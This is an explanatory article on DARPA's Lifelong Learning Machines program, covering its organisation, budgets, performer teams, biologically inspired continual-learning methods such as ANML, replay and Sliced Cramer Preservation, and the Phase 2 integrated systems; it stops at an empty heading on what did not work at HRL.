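# DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines program: structure, technical areas and performer teams

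## What DARPA asked for and how the program was organised

Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the branch of the US Department of Defense that funds high-risk research by universities, companies and laboratories. DARPA announced the program in March 2017, and its contracts ran until 2022. L2M studied machine learning that continues after a system enters service. DARPA's summary page, *L2M*, gives the aim as systems that become "increasingly expert while performing tasks", stay within safety limits, and apply old skills to new situations without losing them. L2M researchers call this lifelong learning, and use "continual learning" to mean almost the same thing.

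The military wanted machines that keep learning because conditions in the field change. In *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, a statement to a Senate subcommittee, DARPA's deputy director Highnam (2019) described machines that would improve during use, recover from surprises and not drift "out of sync with the world".

### A network that stops learning

A neural network's weights are the numbers that determine its output for each input. Training adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are good enough. Engineers then usually fix the weights and deploy the system. If it makes a mistake on an input its training did not cover, it will repeat that mistake every time, because its weights no longer change. In DARPA's launch announcement for the program, *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017), program manager Hava Siegelmann described the only remedy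 then available, taking the system out of service and retraining it with more data, as "just not scalable."

Praveen Pilly of HRL Laboratories, a California research company, later described that routine for a self-driving car in slides included in DARPA's *New Opportunities for Lifelong Learning Machines* (2021), a workshop record. The car logs unexpected events, a data centre retrains the base model, engineers recheck every core skill, and the car receives the software update several weeks later.

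The delay is only half the trouble. Retraining on the new data alone damages what the network already knew, and a model with two weights is enough to show how. Suppose the model decides how many seconds before a junction a car should start to brake, by the rule

seconds = w₁ + w₂ × d

where d is 1 on a dry road and 0 on snow. The right answer on a dry road is 2. Start both weights at zero and train on dry roads only. The standard method, gradient descent, nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and here it raises both equally until w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. Dry roads now come out right.

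Then it snows, and the right answer on snow is 5. Training on snow alone changes only w₁, because d = 0 removes w₂ from the sum, and it stops at w₁ = 5. The answer for snow is now correct, but the answer for a dry road is 5 + 1 = 6, so the car brakes earlier on a dry road than on snow.

This loss of earlier skills when a network trains on something new is called catastrophic forgetting. The model could have handled both tasks with w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −3, which would give 5 on snow and 2 on a dry road. It missed that solution because the second round of training contained no dry-road examples and so didn't measure the error on dry roads.

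One simple way to prevent the forgetting is to mix the old examples in with the new ones. This works here, but engineers then have to store all the old data, and each retraining takes longer than the last. Another is to lock the weights after the first task. The model then stays right about dry roads, but its answer for snow never changes from 1 second. A learner needs both plasticity, meaning weights that readily change, and stability, meaning that old skills survive the change. Increasing one tends to reduce the other. *Adaptive Learning Through Active Neuromodulation (ALAN)* (Aguilar-Simon, Brna and colleagues, 2022), the final report on the L2M project of the company Teledyne Scientific & Imaging, uses the standard name for this, the stability-plasticity dilemma. In a real network, where a single weight may serve many tasks at once, nobody can work out by hand which weights to lock and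 which to let change.

### The five capabilities

Siegelmann, in *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)*, a set of slides from July 2018, listed five core capabilities of an L2M system.

1. Continual learning. The system learns during execution, from data that are "not i.i.d.". The abbreviation stands for "independent and identically distributed", the condition that ordinary training assumes: every example is a random draw from one unchanging pool. A car on the road gets no such thing. It gets a week of snow and then none for ten months, which is the order of events that ruined the braking model.
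2. Adaptation to new tasks and circumstances. Earlier skills have to help in novel situations, and have to survive the learning. This asks for more than a good memory. A system that trained a fresh, separate network for every task would forget nothing and would still fail, because no task would benefit from any other.
3. Goal-driven perception. The system selects its input signals according to its mission. Aguilar-Simon and colleagues give a case that makes the point well: a drone monitoring traffic needs one set of visual features to recognise a car it should report, and another to recognise a wall it should not hit.
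4. Selective plasticity. The system balances stability against plasticity, which includes "knowing when to learn". A broken sensor produces novel data too, and a learner that absorbed everything novel would absorb the fault.
5. Safety and monitoring. The system has to behave correctly although it keeps changing. Engineers can test a fixed network before they field it and rely on the result. Once a network alters its own weights, those tests describe an earlier version of it.

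From the start, DARPA asked for limits that a learning system "cannot override", and for ways to monitor the system, restrict how far it could adapt, and step in when necessary.

Of the items on the list, continual learning and adaptation are results that a tester can observe by running tasks in sequence. Selective plasticity is more of a means, because a user whose system kept its old skills and learned new ones would not much care how it selected which weights to change. Safety is the hardest to score, since someone must first define correct behaviour in circumstances that nobody foresaw.

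Siegelmann also described the goal in theoretical terms. Her slides classed today's computers as Turing machines, named after Alan Turing's 1936 model of computation, which change their output according to the input. They contrasted these with "Super-Turing" machines, which would change their program according to the input. She wanted systems to combine the two, as she thought living things do, by following a program, revising it when necessary and keeping the revision for later use. The contrast is less stark for software, because an ordinary computer can already run a program that rewrites its own weights. The practical difference is whether learning happens only before deployment or continues afterwards.

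### Two technical areas

DARPA divided the work into two technical areas. Technical area 1 (TA1) was for complete learning systems and their components. It covered research on network theory, algorithms, software and computer architectures, as well as the monitoring and control tools. Siegelmann also included theory, particularly ways to combine learning from labelled examples, from unlabelled data and from rewards, which researchers mostly studied separately. Each TA1 team would build a demonstration, either purely in software or with a physical system, according to FedScoop's *DARPA wants to teach machines to handle new situations like ‘biological systems’*, a news report that quotes the solicitation.

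Technical area 2 (TA2) covered biology. Its teams were to study how living things learn and turn their findings into algorithms. DARPA expected each team to combine disciplines such as neuroscience, mathematics, computer science and engineering. For fiscal year 2018, DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) scheduled plans for how new biological mechanisms "will be proven and measured in software". In its March 2019 budget document, *Defense Research Sciences*, DARPA wanted the first biological insights translated into algorithms in fiscal year 2020, along with evidence that those algorithms improved lifelong learning.

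The case for looking to biology is that animals learn throughout life without losing their old skills wholesale each time. This proves that lifelong learning is possible, though it may depend on living cells in some way that software cannot copy. DARPA left that question open, writing that TA2 would consider "whether and how" biological principles could apply to machine learning.

DARPA wanted the program to look beyond human brains to "lower animal brains, and even organisms without brains", because of their "reduced complexity, yet remarkable behaviors", according to the solicitation quoted by FedScoop. Researchers have a better chance of understanding the whole of a small system, and engineers have a better chance of building it. In his slides for the 2021 workshop that DARPA documented, Angel Yanguas-Gil of Argonne National Laboratory listed about 1,000,000 neurons for a bee and 100,000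 for a fruit fly, running on roughly a thousandth of a watt. Yet a bee can learn routes to several places miles from its hive and choose among them by the time of day. Yanguas-Gil also acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to put the pieces together. Organisms without brains extend the idea to adaptation that doesn't involve neurons. A team at Tufts University studied a related question, how animals such as salamanders regenerate.

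### From solicitation to final reports

DARPA announced L2M as a four-year program on 16 March 2017 and invited researchers to a meeting in Arlington, Virginia, on 30 March. The formal call for proposals, HR001117S0016, followed on 12 April (Mishory, 2017, *DARPA solicits information for new lifelong machine learning program*). Wright (2017) forwarded the call, which had a deadline of 21 June, to academic computer scientists in *DARPA Broad Agency Announcement*. FedScoop reported that DARPA ruled out "incremental improvements to the existing state of practice". DARPA expected work to begin on 1 November.

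SRI International, a research institute in California, received its contract award on 29 January 2018. Teledyne's contract began on 23 March. DARPA announced on 3 May that it had chosen its research teams, and HRL's contract began in June.

The work had two phases. In Phase 1 the teams developed separate components, each meant to solve part of the problem. Teledyne's report divides this phase into 1a and 1b, each with experiments and a demonstration. In 1a a simulated drone learned to recognise cars from the air, and in 1b it learned to avoid obstacles. Pilly (2022) counts nine components from Phase 1 in HRL's final report, *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)*.

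In Phase 2 the teams joined such components into whole systems, working in five consortia called system groups, each under one lead organisation. Teledyne led one of them and recruited two other performers (DARPA's word for organisations it funds to do research) from Phase 1. Evaluations took place every three months and were named after the month of Phase 2, such as M9 for the ninth month and M12 for the twelfth. According to its 2019 budget document, DARPA wanted this phase to demonstrate a system with all five capabilities and to show that the combination did significantly better than systems with a single focus. That result was far from certain, since components that work well alone can interfere with each other.

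Siegelmann managed the program from its launch until at least March 2019. By October 2021 Ted Senator was the manager, and the emphasis had moved towards "practical systems" that could be used outside the laboratory.

Sources differ on which part of DARPA housed L2M. Siegelmann's slides and Teledyne's report place it in the Microsystems Technology Office, which deals with electronics. DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019) puts Siegelmann in the Information Innovation Office. The budget documents support the electronics placement, since in fiscal year 2019 DARPA moved L2M from its mathematics and computer science project to Beyond Scaling Sciences, a project on improving electronics with or without further shrinking of transistors. A DARPA spokesman had also told FedScoop in 2017 that L2M belonged to the hardware side of the agency's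 AI work because it sought new circuits that could support learning on the fly. The 2019 release may reflect a move by Siegelmann rather than by the program.

DARPA left the monitoring of at least two contracts to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The laboratory's Sensors Directorate at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio handled Teledyne's, and its Information Directorate in Rome, New York, handled HRL's. SRI's award came from DARPA's own contracts office. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) was the test team, and Teledyne's report includes APL's record of the system's progress against the program's metrics. Testing by a group outside the competing teams mattered because the final reports are otherwise the teams' accounts of their own success.

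Teledyne's contract ended on 31 March 2022 and HRL's in May. By then L2M had already contributed to another DARPA program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, which develops defences against inputs designed to fool a learning system. DARPA described that program as "expanding on technical challenges encountered" in L2M. DARPA returned to continual learning with Environment-driven Conceptual Learning (ECOLE) and named its five teams in *Class is in Session* (2023). ECOLE's agents are meant to learn continually from language and images, but DARPA's announcement does not present the program as a successor to L2M.

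### The money

SAM Daily's *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)* (2018), a reprint of the government's notice, lists SRI's award as $1,066,830 for Phase 1 and $1,097,750 for Phase 2, or $2,164,580 in all. Phase 2 was an option that DARPA had not committed to buying, so the agency could stop after Phase 1 if the components performed poorly.

DARPA budgeted $16.1 million for the whole program in each of fiscal years 2018 and 2019, and in the following year's document it requested $16.2 million for 2020. These figures add up to $48.4 million over three years, but they are budget figures, not spending, and they leave out the program's last two years. Neither document gives a total. In March 2019 DARPA counted 30 performer groups, on grants and contracts "of different duration and size". An even split of $16.1 million would give each group a little over half a million dollars a year, before deducting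 anything for testing.

### Who took part

DARPA's announcements do not give a complete list of those 30 groups. *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning*, the agency's May 2018 announcement of its selection, named only four teams: the University of California, Irvine, Tufts University, the University of Wyoming and Columbia University. Siegelmann's slides from two months later included ideas from the same four and from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the University of Pennsylvania. SRI appears in its award notice, Teledyne and HRL in their final reports, and the University of Southern California in a DARPA release about a robotic limb. Speakers from Argonne, the University of Vermont, the University of Texas at San Antonio and Johns Hopkins University presented L2M work at the 2021 workshop.

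Combining these names does not give the 30. Slides from the system groups list universities by the component each supplied, without showing which held their own DARPA award and which worked under someone else's.

It is even harder to establish which teams worked in which technical area. The May 2018 release describes both areas and the four teams but does not assign any team to an area. A team's subject matter is not a safe guide. Teledyne based its project on acetylcholine, a chemical that regulates learning in the brain, which suggests TA2, but it later led the construction of a complete system, which suggests TA1.

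## The individual team projects and the biology behind them

Whatever their technical area, most L2M teams began with something living things do and tried to build an algorithm from it. *Biological underpinnings for lifelong learning machines* (Kudithipudi, Aguilar-Simon et al., 2022) reviews the biology they drew on. Its 43 authors include Siegelmann and the leads of six of the seven university projects in the table, all except Columbia's. The Wyoming and Vermont project produced the algorithm described in *Learning to Continually Learn* (Beaulieu, Frati et al., 2020). Columbia and Southern California each published their main result in a journal in 2019.

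| Team | Lead | Idea | Main publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming and Vermont | Jeff Clune, Nick Cheney | One network gates another according to context | Beaulieu and colleagues, 2020 |
| UC Irvine | Bruce McNaughton | Fast and slow memory, joined by replay in sleep | Joint review, Kudithipudi and colleagues, 2022 |
| Tufts | Michael Levin | Regeneration and electrical signals between ordinary cells | Joint review, 2022 |
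| Columbia | Hod Lipson | Machines that model themselves | *Task-Agnostic Self-Modeling Machines*, 2019 |
| Southern California | Francisco Valero-Cuevas | Random movement as a way to learn control | *Autonomous functional movements in a tendon-driven limb via limited experience*, 2019 |
| Johns Hopkins | Joshua Vogelstein | Random forests | *Lifelong Learning through Random Forests*, talk, 2021 |
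| UT San Antonio | Dhireesha Kudithipudi | Spiking networks and low-power chips | *TACOS*, workshop paper, 2021 |

Other teams also drew on biology. Argonne worked on insect brains, and Teledyne worked on neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how strongly neurons respond and learn. A group led by Constantine Dovrolis of Georgia Tech joined later for two years, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *DARPA Program Applies Neuroscience to Machine Learning*.

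### ANML: one network gates another

In 2018 DARPA described Wyoming's plan as a system that would use context to select stored "modular memories" and recombine them in new situations. The result was A Neuromodulated Meta-Learning Algorithm, or ANML. Velez and Clune (2017), in *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*, had already used artificial neuromodulation to control how fast different parts of a small network learn. ANML instead controls which parts are active. Beaulieu and colleagues explain the change using the example of an agent that can play chess and ride a bike. Even if it stores the two skills in separate networks, it will do neither well if both networks send commands to its muscles at the same time.

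The braking model, which forgot dry roads as soon as it trained on snow, shows what a gate can do. Rewrite it with two weights and two gates:

seconds = g₁ × w₁ + g₂ × w₂

On a dry road g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 0, and on snow g₁ = 0 and g₂ = 1. Training on dry roads sets w₁ to 2. Training on snow then sets w₂ to 5 but doesn't change w₁, because a weight whose gate is closed has no effect on the answer and so isn't corrected. Both answers stay right, but because no gate is open in both conditions, nothing learned on dry roads helps on snow. Half-open gates would let the two tasks share weights, but would cause some interference between them. ANML learns its gate settings.

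ANML's two networks receive the same image. The prediction network extracts features from the image and uses them to classify it. The neuromodulatory network produces a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and ANML multiplies the feature by that number. Training repeats four steps.

1. Take 20 images of one handwritten character. Copy the prediction network, and set the copy's output weights for that character to random values so that it has to learn the character afresh.
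2. Train the copy on the 20 images, one at a time.
3. Test it on those 20 images and on 64 more, drawn at random from all the training characters. A copy that learned the new character by damaging the others scores badly.
4. Trace the error back through all 20 updates. Adjust the gating network, and the prediction network's starting weights, so that the next copy will do better.

Beaulieu and colleagues ran 20,000 of these rounds. Researchers call the method meta-learning because it trains a system to become a better learner. Its training score measures forgetting, whereas earlier remedies relied on hand-written rules, for instance about which weights to protect.

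### The Omniglot test

Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters, with 20 images of each. ANML trained on 963 of them. The researchers then drew up to 600 new characters from the other 660 and presented 15 images of each, one image at a time and one character after another, without returning to earlier characters. With 600 characters, this made 9,000 updates, 8,985 of them after the last image of the first character. Each update changed only the last layer of the prediction network. The researchers then tested the network on the remaining five images of every character. They repeated the experiment with ten trained models, using ten random sequences for each.

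After learning 600 characters, ANML identified 63.8% of the unseen images, compared with one in 600 for guessing. The method it built on, Javed and White's Online-aware Meta-Learning (OML), has no gating network and reached 18.2%, or 44.2% when only its last layer could change. ANML reached 71% when the images came in shuffled order, which removes the main cause of forgetting. Its 63.8% is 90% of that score, matching the share of non-sequential performance that the team reported in its slides for DARPA's 2021 workshop.

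The 90% is a fair measure of how little ANML forgot, but it is not ANML's accuracy, since ANML still misclassified more than a third of the images. The researchers also searched for the best learning rate for each sequence length, which would be possible in the field only if the number of tasks were known in advance.

The gates seemed to work as intended. About 53% of the features were active before gating and 6% after, and every feature was active for at least one character. The network was therefore using different small sets of features for different characters, much as the braking model uses different weights for the two road conditions.

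But Frati, Traft and colleagues (2023) found that the gating network was unnecessary. In *Reset It and Forget It*, a follow-up that Clune and Cheney co-wrote, their reimplementation reached 67% accuracy with or without it. When they kept the gates but removed the random reset in step 1, accuracy fell to 41.5%. Resets even helped ordinary training on shuffled images, without meta-learning, raising the later sequential score from 42.0% to 56.4%. OML's inventors had treated the resets as inessential. Frati and colleagues think that repeated resets push the earlier layers towards features from which a fresh output layer can learn quickly, which helps because the test starts with a fresh output layer.

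The ANML project found a way to reduce forgetting, but it wasn't the one drawn from biology. The resets also helped on photographs, though scores there were low. On a sequence of 20 new classes from Mini-ImageNet, the best method reached 30.2%, against 6.3% after ordinary training. *NeuMoSync* (2026), which cites ANML, still proposes neuromodulation as a way to keep networks plastic.

### Irvine: hippocampus, cortex and sleep

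As a rat moves about, cells in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, fire in the order of the places it visits. While the rat sleeps, the same cells fire in the same order, but much faster. McNaughton's L2M project at Irvine started from this replay, which he and another researcher reported in 1994. In an influential explanation described by Kudithipudi and colleagues, the hippocampus learns quickly and replays new experiences to the cortex, which learns slowly and mixes them with replays of what it has already learned. This is the old remedy of training on old and new examples together, but it doesn't require a complete archive.

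The Irvine team planned a system that would predict outcomes by comparing new inputs with its memories. Siegelmann expected the combination of fast and slow learning to determine which connections should change. The best data on replay within L2M come from HRL, where Pilly reported a test in which a memory network learned to predict the next frame in six Atari games, one game after another. Its error on earlier games rose by 134% without replay and by less than 2% with it.

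Kudithipudi and colleagues cite work in which it was enough to replay a small sample, only the memories most similar to the new material, or compressed versions of the original images. They also cite a model that Jeffrey Krichmar, another Irvine researcher, developed with a co-author, which uses neuromodulation to determine whether a new experience fits an existing framework of memories or needs its own. These results support the principle that McNaughton started from, but they do not test the system his team proposed.

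### Tufts: learning without neurons

Levin's project at Tufts started the furthest from machine learning. When a planarian flatworm is cut into pieces, each piece regrows a whole body. If researchers briefly alter the electrical signals between its cells, a piece can regrow with two heads. When that worm is cut again, its pieces also grow two heads, although their genes are normal. The cells have in effect stored a body plan outside the brain and the genome. DARPA hoped that such mechanisms would lead to robots that change their structure and function to suit new surroundings.

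The project's most computer-like product is a simulated bioelectric network. Its nodes are ordinary cells with voltages, and its links are gap junctions, the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange charged particles. Researchers trained one such network as an AND gate, a circuit that switches on only when both of its inputs are on. This shows that tissue without neurons could compute, but an AND gate is the simplest kind of computation, and a single fixed task can't show whether a network forgets. Kudithipudi and colleagues also propose an agent whose body, modelled in this way, would go on adapting after losing its brain.

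Researchers at Tufts and Vermont also built with living material. Skin cells separated from an animal assembled themselves into small moving clusters that repaired cuts within minutes and, in groups, swept debris into piles. This behavior is closer to self-repair than to learning a series of tasks, and nobody has yet turned it into an algorithm that lets a machine keep old skills while it gains new ones.

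### Columbia: machines that model themselves

Lipson's group wanted a robot to learn a model of its own body, separate from any task. The robot could then use the same model for a new task, and if its arm were bent, it could relearn the model without relearning the task.

*A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019) describes how Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson tried this on an arm with four joints. The arm first moved at random and recorded about 1,000 trajectories of 100 points each. After less than 35 hours of training on these, a neural network could predict the arm's position to within about four centimetres. Using this model to plan, the arm picked up objects and dropped them into a container every time when it could correct its position at each step, and 44% of the time when it could not. The researchers then replaced one part with a deformed one. The robot detected the change,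 retrained the model and resumed the task with little loss of performance. Siegelmann listed the arm as the program's "result 1".

Later versions learned from cameras. Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022) describes a robot arm surrounded by five cameras. In three hours, a network learned what space the arm fills after each motor command, with an error of about 1% of the workspace. According to Columbia Engineering, Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson published another method in February 2025, in which a robot learns its shape and movement by observing itself. In The Engineer's *Robots learn resilience by observing their motions*, Hu suggested that a factory arm knocked out of alignment could use this method to correct its movements and carry on welding.

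Chen and Tan (2026), at Sun Yat-sen University, have since found a weakness in learning from images. In *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, they compared two models of a simulated arm that produced almost equally good pictures of it, but one misplaced the end of the arm by 34 millimetres on average and the other by 2.5. Their method adds a few direct measurements of the end's position. On a real arm, its median error was 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 for a calibrated standard model.

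Lipson's other project applied self-modelling to the network itself. A quine is a computer program that prints its own source code. In *Neural Network Quine*, Chang and Lipson (2018) tried to train a network to output its own weights. The first obstacle was size, since a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights. Their network therefore output one weight at a time, taking the weight's position as input and returning its value. The connections from the input would have had more weights than the input had positions for, so the researchers fixed those weights at random values and excluded them from the task, which left 20,100 weights to reproduce.

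The harder problem is that the target is the network's own weights, which change during training. For example, suppose a network has one weight, w, and outputs 2w. If w is 1, the output should be 1 but is 2. Training lowers w to 0.5, which makes the output 1, but the output should now be 0.5. Another round lowers w to 0.25, and the error remains. The network reproduces itself perfectly only when w is zero, and then it is useless.

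Chang and Lipson measured the error as the sum of squared differences between each weight and the network's prediction of it. Ordinary training reduced the error from 90.16 to 32.10. Alternating training with a step that overwrites the weights with the network's own predictions reduced it to 0.86, a typical error of 0.0065 per weight. Overwriting without training led straight to the all-zero solution.

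DARPA announced that the team had "identified and solved" the challenges of a self-reproducing network, which overstates the result. A second network, trained both to copy itself and to read handwritten digits, scored 90.41% on the digits, compared with 96.33% for an identical network trained only to read them, and its copying got worse as training went on. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) also objects that such a network depends on outside machinery to train it and to install the copy. The experiment did not involve a sequence of tasks. Its connection with lifelong learning is the hope that a network with a model of its own structure could use that model to improve itself.

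### Southern California: two minutes of movement

Valero-Cuevas's team worked on limbs moved by tendons, like those of animals. When three tendons control two joints, many combinations of tension produce the same turning force, but each joint movement determines how far every tendon must wind in or out. This makes the control equations awkward to write. The team's General-to-Particular algorithm (G2P) controls the limb without using these equations.

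The robot starts with "motor babbling", sending random commands to its motors while sensors record how the joints move. A neural network learns from this data which commands produce a given movement. The robot then attempts a useful movement, and each attempt supplies more training data. *Autonomous Functional Locomotion in a Tendon-Driven Limb via Limited Experience* (2018) reports that this worked on a single leg, in simulation and in hardware. According to DARPA, the babbling took five minutes.

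Marjaninejad, Urbina-Meléndez and Valero-Cuevas (2019), in *Simple Kinematic Feedback Enhances Autonomous Learning in Bio-Inspired Tendon-Driven Systems*, cut this to one minute by feeding joint-angle errors back to the controller. The feedback corrected the movement, as expected, and also produced more relevant data to learn from. It helped even with sensor delays of up to a tenth of a second.

By 2021 the team had moved to a simulated robot with four such legs and a touch sensor in each paw. It learned a cyclical leg movement from one minute of babbling and six ten-second attempts. The robot went through this two-minute routine in the air, on the floor, with a light load and with a heavy one, for a total of eight minutes. The median error in joint angle was below four degrees for all four conditions combined, so it doesn't show how much practice with a load disturbed what the robot had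 learned in the air. A separate network for each leg did significantly better than one network for all four. The value of the touch sensors remained uncertain.

*Brain-Body-Task Co-Adaptation can Improve Autonomous Learning and Speed of Bipedal Walking* (2024) continues this work and reports that two-legged robots learned to walk more successfully when their babbling avoided commands that make tendons pull against each other. In *Hardware Implementation of a Zero-Prior-Knowledge Approach to Lifelong Learning in Kinematic Control* (2025), the group ran an expanded version of G2P on a physical four-legged robot and presented the result as a proof of principle.

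### Johns Hopkins and San Antonio

Vogelstein's project at Johns Hopkins used random forests, which are large sets of decision trees that vote on an answer. Each tree is a branching series of questions about the input. Engineers can avoid forgetting by growing new trees for each new task and leaving the old ones untouched. However, the forest gets bigger with every task, and the new trees help with old tasks only if the system finds a way to combine their votes. Vogelstein has since called for a broader change of aim, arguing in *Prospective Learning* that learning is about the future, including problems far outside past experience.

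Kudithipudi's team in San Antonio concentrated on energy use. Units in a spiking network communicate by brief pulses, and the team estimated that each pulse uses about 20 trillionths of a joule. Its TACOS algorithm changes each connection by a local rule, without needing a label for the current task, and the model doesn't grow as tasks accumulate. After one pass through the data, its average accuracy was higher than that of leading methods that penalise changes to important weights. The comparison covered tasks in which the inputs change but the possible answers stay the same, an easier setting than ANML's stream of new characters.

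The team designed a chip called GENESIS to run TACOS. The chip uses memristors, components whose electrical resistance can store a weight. The team reported a 161-fold power saving and twice the speed of leading AI chips. These figures don't measure how well the chip retains what it has learned. An earlier design, based on insect brains, trained on about 3,000 images a second using less than a watt.

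### Which mechanisms became algorithms

Kudithipudi and colleagues compared nine biological mechanisms with the abilities that a lifelong learner needs, first in animals and then in machines. By 2022, five of the nine, including replay, neuromodulation, gating by context and neurogenesis, had led to algorithms that reduce forgetting. Algorithms imitate neurogenesis, the growth of new neurons, by adding units for new material and pruning them to limit the growth.

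The fifth was metaplasticity, in which a connection's history affects how readily it changes. A biological connection can store only four or five bits long-term, and it seems to protect them by making quick changes temporary and letting only repeated signals cause lasting ones. In one artificial version, each weight has two possible values and a hidden running total that determines when it flips. A network of these weights learned complex datasets in sequence without forgetting the earlier ones.

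Layered control and the combination of several senses were also used in working robots, though mainly to help them move and cope with noise. Levin's two mechanisms, bioelectric networks and reconfigurable organisms, developed least beyond analogy. The review classifies the studies behind both as biological simulation.

An algorithm can include a biological mechanism without owing its success to it. The review cites ANML as an example of neuromodulation, but a year later its creators showed that it worked as well without neuromodulation. Engineers had also developed methods that store examples, grow networks and protect weights, by routes that the review calls less clearly biological. These methods closely resemble replay, neurogenesis and metaplasticity, respectively. Biology may have contributed less to the basic methods than to making them more efficient, for example by replaying only a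 small sample of memories.

Kudithipudi and colleagues cautioned that many of the results were small demonstrations of single abilities. They recommended building systems that combine several mechanisms, which DARPA's Phase 2 teams were by then trying to do.

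## The five integrated systems of Phase 2

The five system groups of Phase 2 each worked in a different simulator. According to Baker, New and colleagues (2023) in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, the aim was mainly to explore lifelong learning in a broad range of settings, not to find the best system.

| Leader | Partners | Simulator | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
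| University of Pennsylvania | Not clear from the joint paper's author list | AI Habitat (realistic interiors) | A household robot searches indoor spaces |
| Teledyne | Missouri University of Science and Technology; UC Irvine with UC San Diego | AirSim (drones) | Recognise emergency vehicles, traffic lights and stop signs from several heights and at several times of day |
| HRL Laboratories | Johns Hopkins University, Baylor College of Medicine, IT University of Copenhagen | CARLA (driving) | Drive a car or motorcycle in the correct or the opposite lane, in varying weather and light |
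| Argonne National Laboratory | Not clear from the joint paper's author list | L2Explorer | Explore an open world |
| SRI International | American University, Georgia Tech, Rochester Institute of Technology, University of Rochester | StarCraft II | Play a series of short strategy games |

The joint paper also has authors from Brown University, the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the University of Texas at Austin and at San Antonio, and Sandia National Laboratories, among others. The author list gives their employers but not their system groups.

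### HRL: from camera image to action

Without its lifelong-learning components, HRL's system, STELLAR, is a fairly ordinary driving program. The CARLA simulator runs at 20 steps a second. At each step, an encoder network compresses the camera image into a short list of numbers. An "actor" network uses the list to choose a driving action, and a "critic" network estimates how much reward will follow. The simulator then returns the actual reward, and training adjusts the networks. In the first evaluation, the penalty for a collision equalled the reward for five metres of progress.

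HRL added 11 components to this core. Some affect the input, such as Neuromodulated Attention, which highlights the parts of an image that matter to the current goal. Others affect how the networks learn. The two safety components act last and can change an action before the vehicle carries it out.

| Main job | Component | Supplier or main authors |
|---|---|---|
| Protect old skills | Sliced Cramer Preservation: resists changes to important weights | HRL and Loughborough University |
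| Protect old skills | SCP++: preserves the network's mapping from inputs to outputs | Johns Hopkins |
| Protect old skills | Metaplasticity Kernel Model | Baylor |
| Protect old skills | Self-Preserving World Model: generates replays of earlier tasks | HRL |
| Protect old skills | Probabilistic Program Neurogenesis: adds neurons when learning stalls | HRL |
| Speed new learning | Context-Skill Model: separates the current context from the basic skill | Tutum, Abdulquddos and Miikkulainen |
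| Speed new learning | Plastic Neuromodulated Network: adjusts neural activity to suit the task | Loughborough and HRL |
| Speed new learning | Modulated Hebbian Network: connects rare rewards with much earlier actions | Loughborough, HRL and UC Irvine |
| Speed new learning | Neuromodulated Attention: notices a change of goal and searches for the new one | UC Irvine and HRL |
| Guard safety | Reflexive Adaptation: replaces a dangerous action with a short emergency manoeuvre | HRL and Mouret |
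| Guard safety | Meta-Learned Instinct Network: steers exploration away from hazards | IT University of Copenhagen |

The division is rough. Neurogenesis also makes room for new tasks, and Baylor's component belongs with the protective ones mainly because it is based on metaplasticity.

Pilly reports large gains for several components when HRL's team tested them separately in Phase 1. Neuromodulated Attention detected a change of task within 10 samples and identified the new task within 20 to 30. The instinct network had about 10,000 times fewer safety violations than a standard learner in a set of simulated robot tasks.

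HRL built the full system in stages. The first version had two components, Sliced Cramer Preservation and the world model. Later versions had six, eight, ten and finally all 11.

### Sliced Cramer Preservation

Some of a network's weights affect its answers on old tasks much more than others do. Sliced Cramer Preservation, a five-step method, holds those weights near their old values and leaves the rest free to change for new tasks.

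1. After the network has learned a task, run examples of that task through it and collect the outputs of a chosen layer.
2. Pick a random direction in the space of outputs and project every output onto it. An output may be a list of hundreds of numbers, and the projection, or "slice", reduces it to one.
3. Average the projected outputs. Calculate how quickly this average changes when each weight changes slightly, and square the result.
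4. Repeat with many random directions. The mean of a weight's squared results is its importance.
5. Discard the examples. When training on the next task, minimise

error on the new task + λ × the sum over all weights of importance × (weight − old weight)²

The number λ sets how stiffly the network resists change.

The method started as a form of replay in which a network stores its old examples and is penalized whenever the distribution of its outputs on them changes. HRL measured that change with the Cramér distance, which compares the cumulative curves of two distributions. For small changes in the weights, a second-order approximation of this penalty requires only an importance value for each weight, so the network no longer has to store the examples.

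A variant of the gated braking model shows the benefit. Suppose the answer is w₁ on a dry road and 0.5 × w₁ + w₂ on snow. Training on dry roads sets w₁ to 2 and leaves w₂ at 0. Only w₁ affects the dry-road answer, so w₁ has an importance of 1 and w₂ has an importance of 0. Ordinary training on snow would then change w₁ to 3.6 and w₂ to 3.2. This gives the correct 5 seconds on snow but raises the dry-road answer from 2 to 3.6. With the penalty, w₁ stays at 2 and w₂ rises to 4. Both answers are then correct, and the snow answer depends partly on the value of w₁ learned on dry roads.

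The penalty works less well in the original braking model, where seconds = w₁ + w₂ × d. Both weights are 1 after dry-road training and affect the dry-road prediction equally. With λ = 1, training on snow stops at w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1. The model then predicts 3 seconds on snow, where the correct answer is 5, and 4 seconds on a dry road, where the correct answer is 2. Weights of w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −3 would make both predictions correct, but training can't reach them because the penalty treats each weight separately, even when a fall in one cancels a rise in the other.

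In HRL's Phase 1 tests, the method produced about 25% less forgetting than two earlier methods of the same family, Elastic Weight Consolidation and Memory Aware Synapses, and performed about 30% better on new tasks.

### What did not work at HRL

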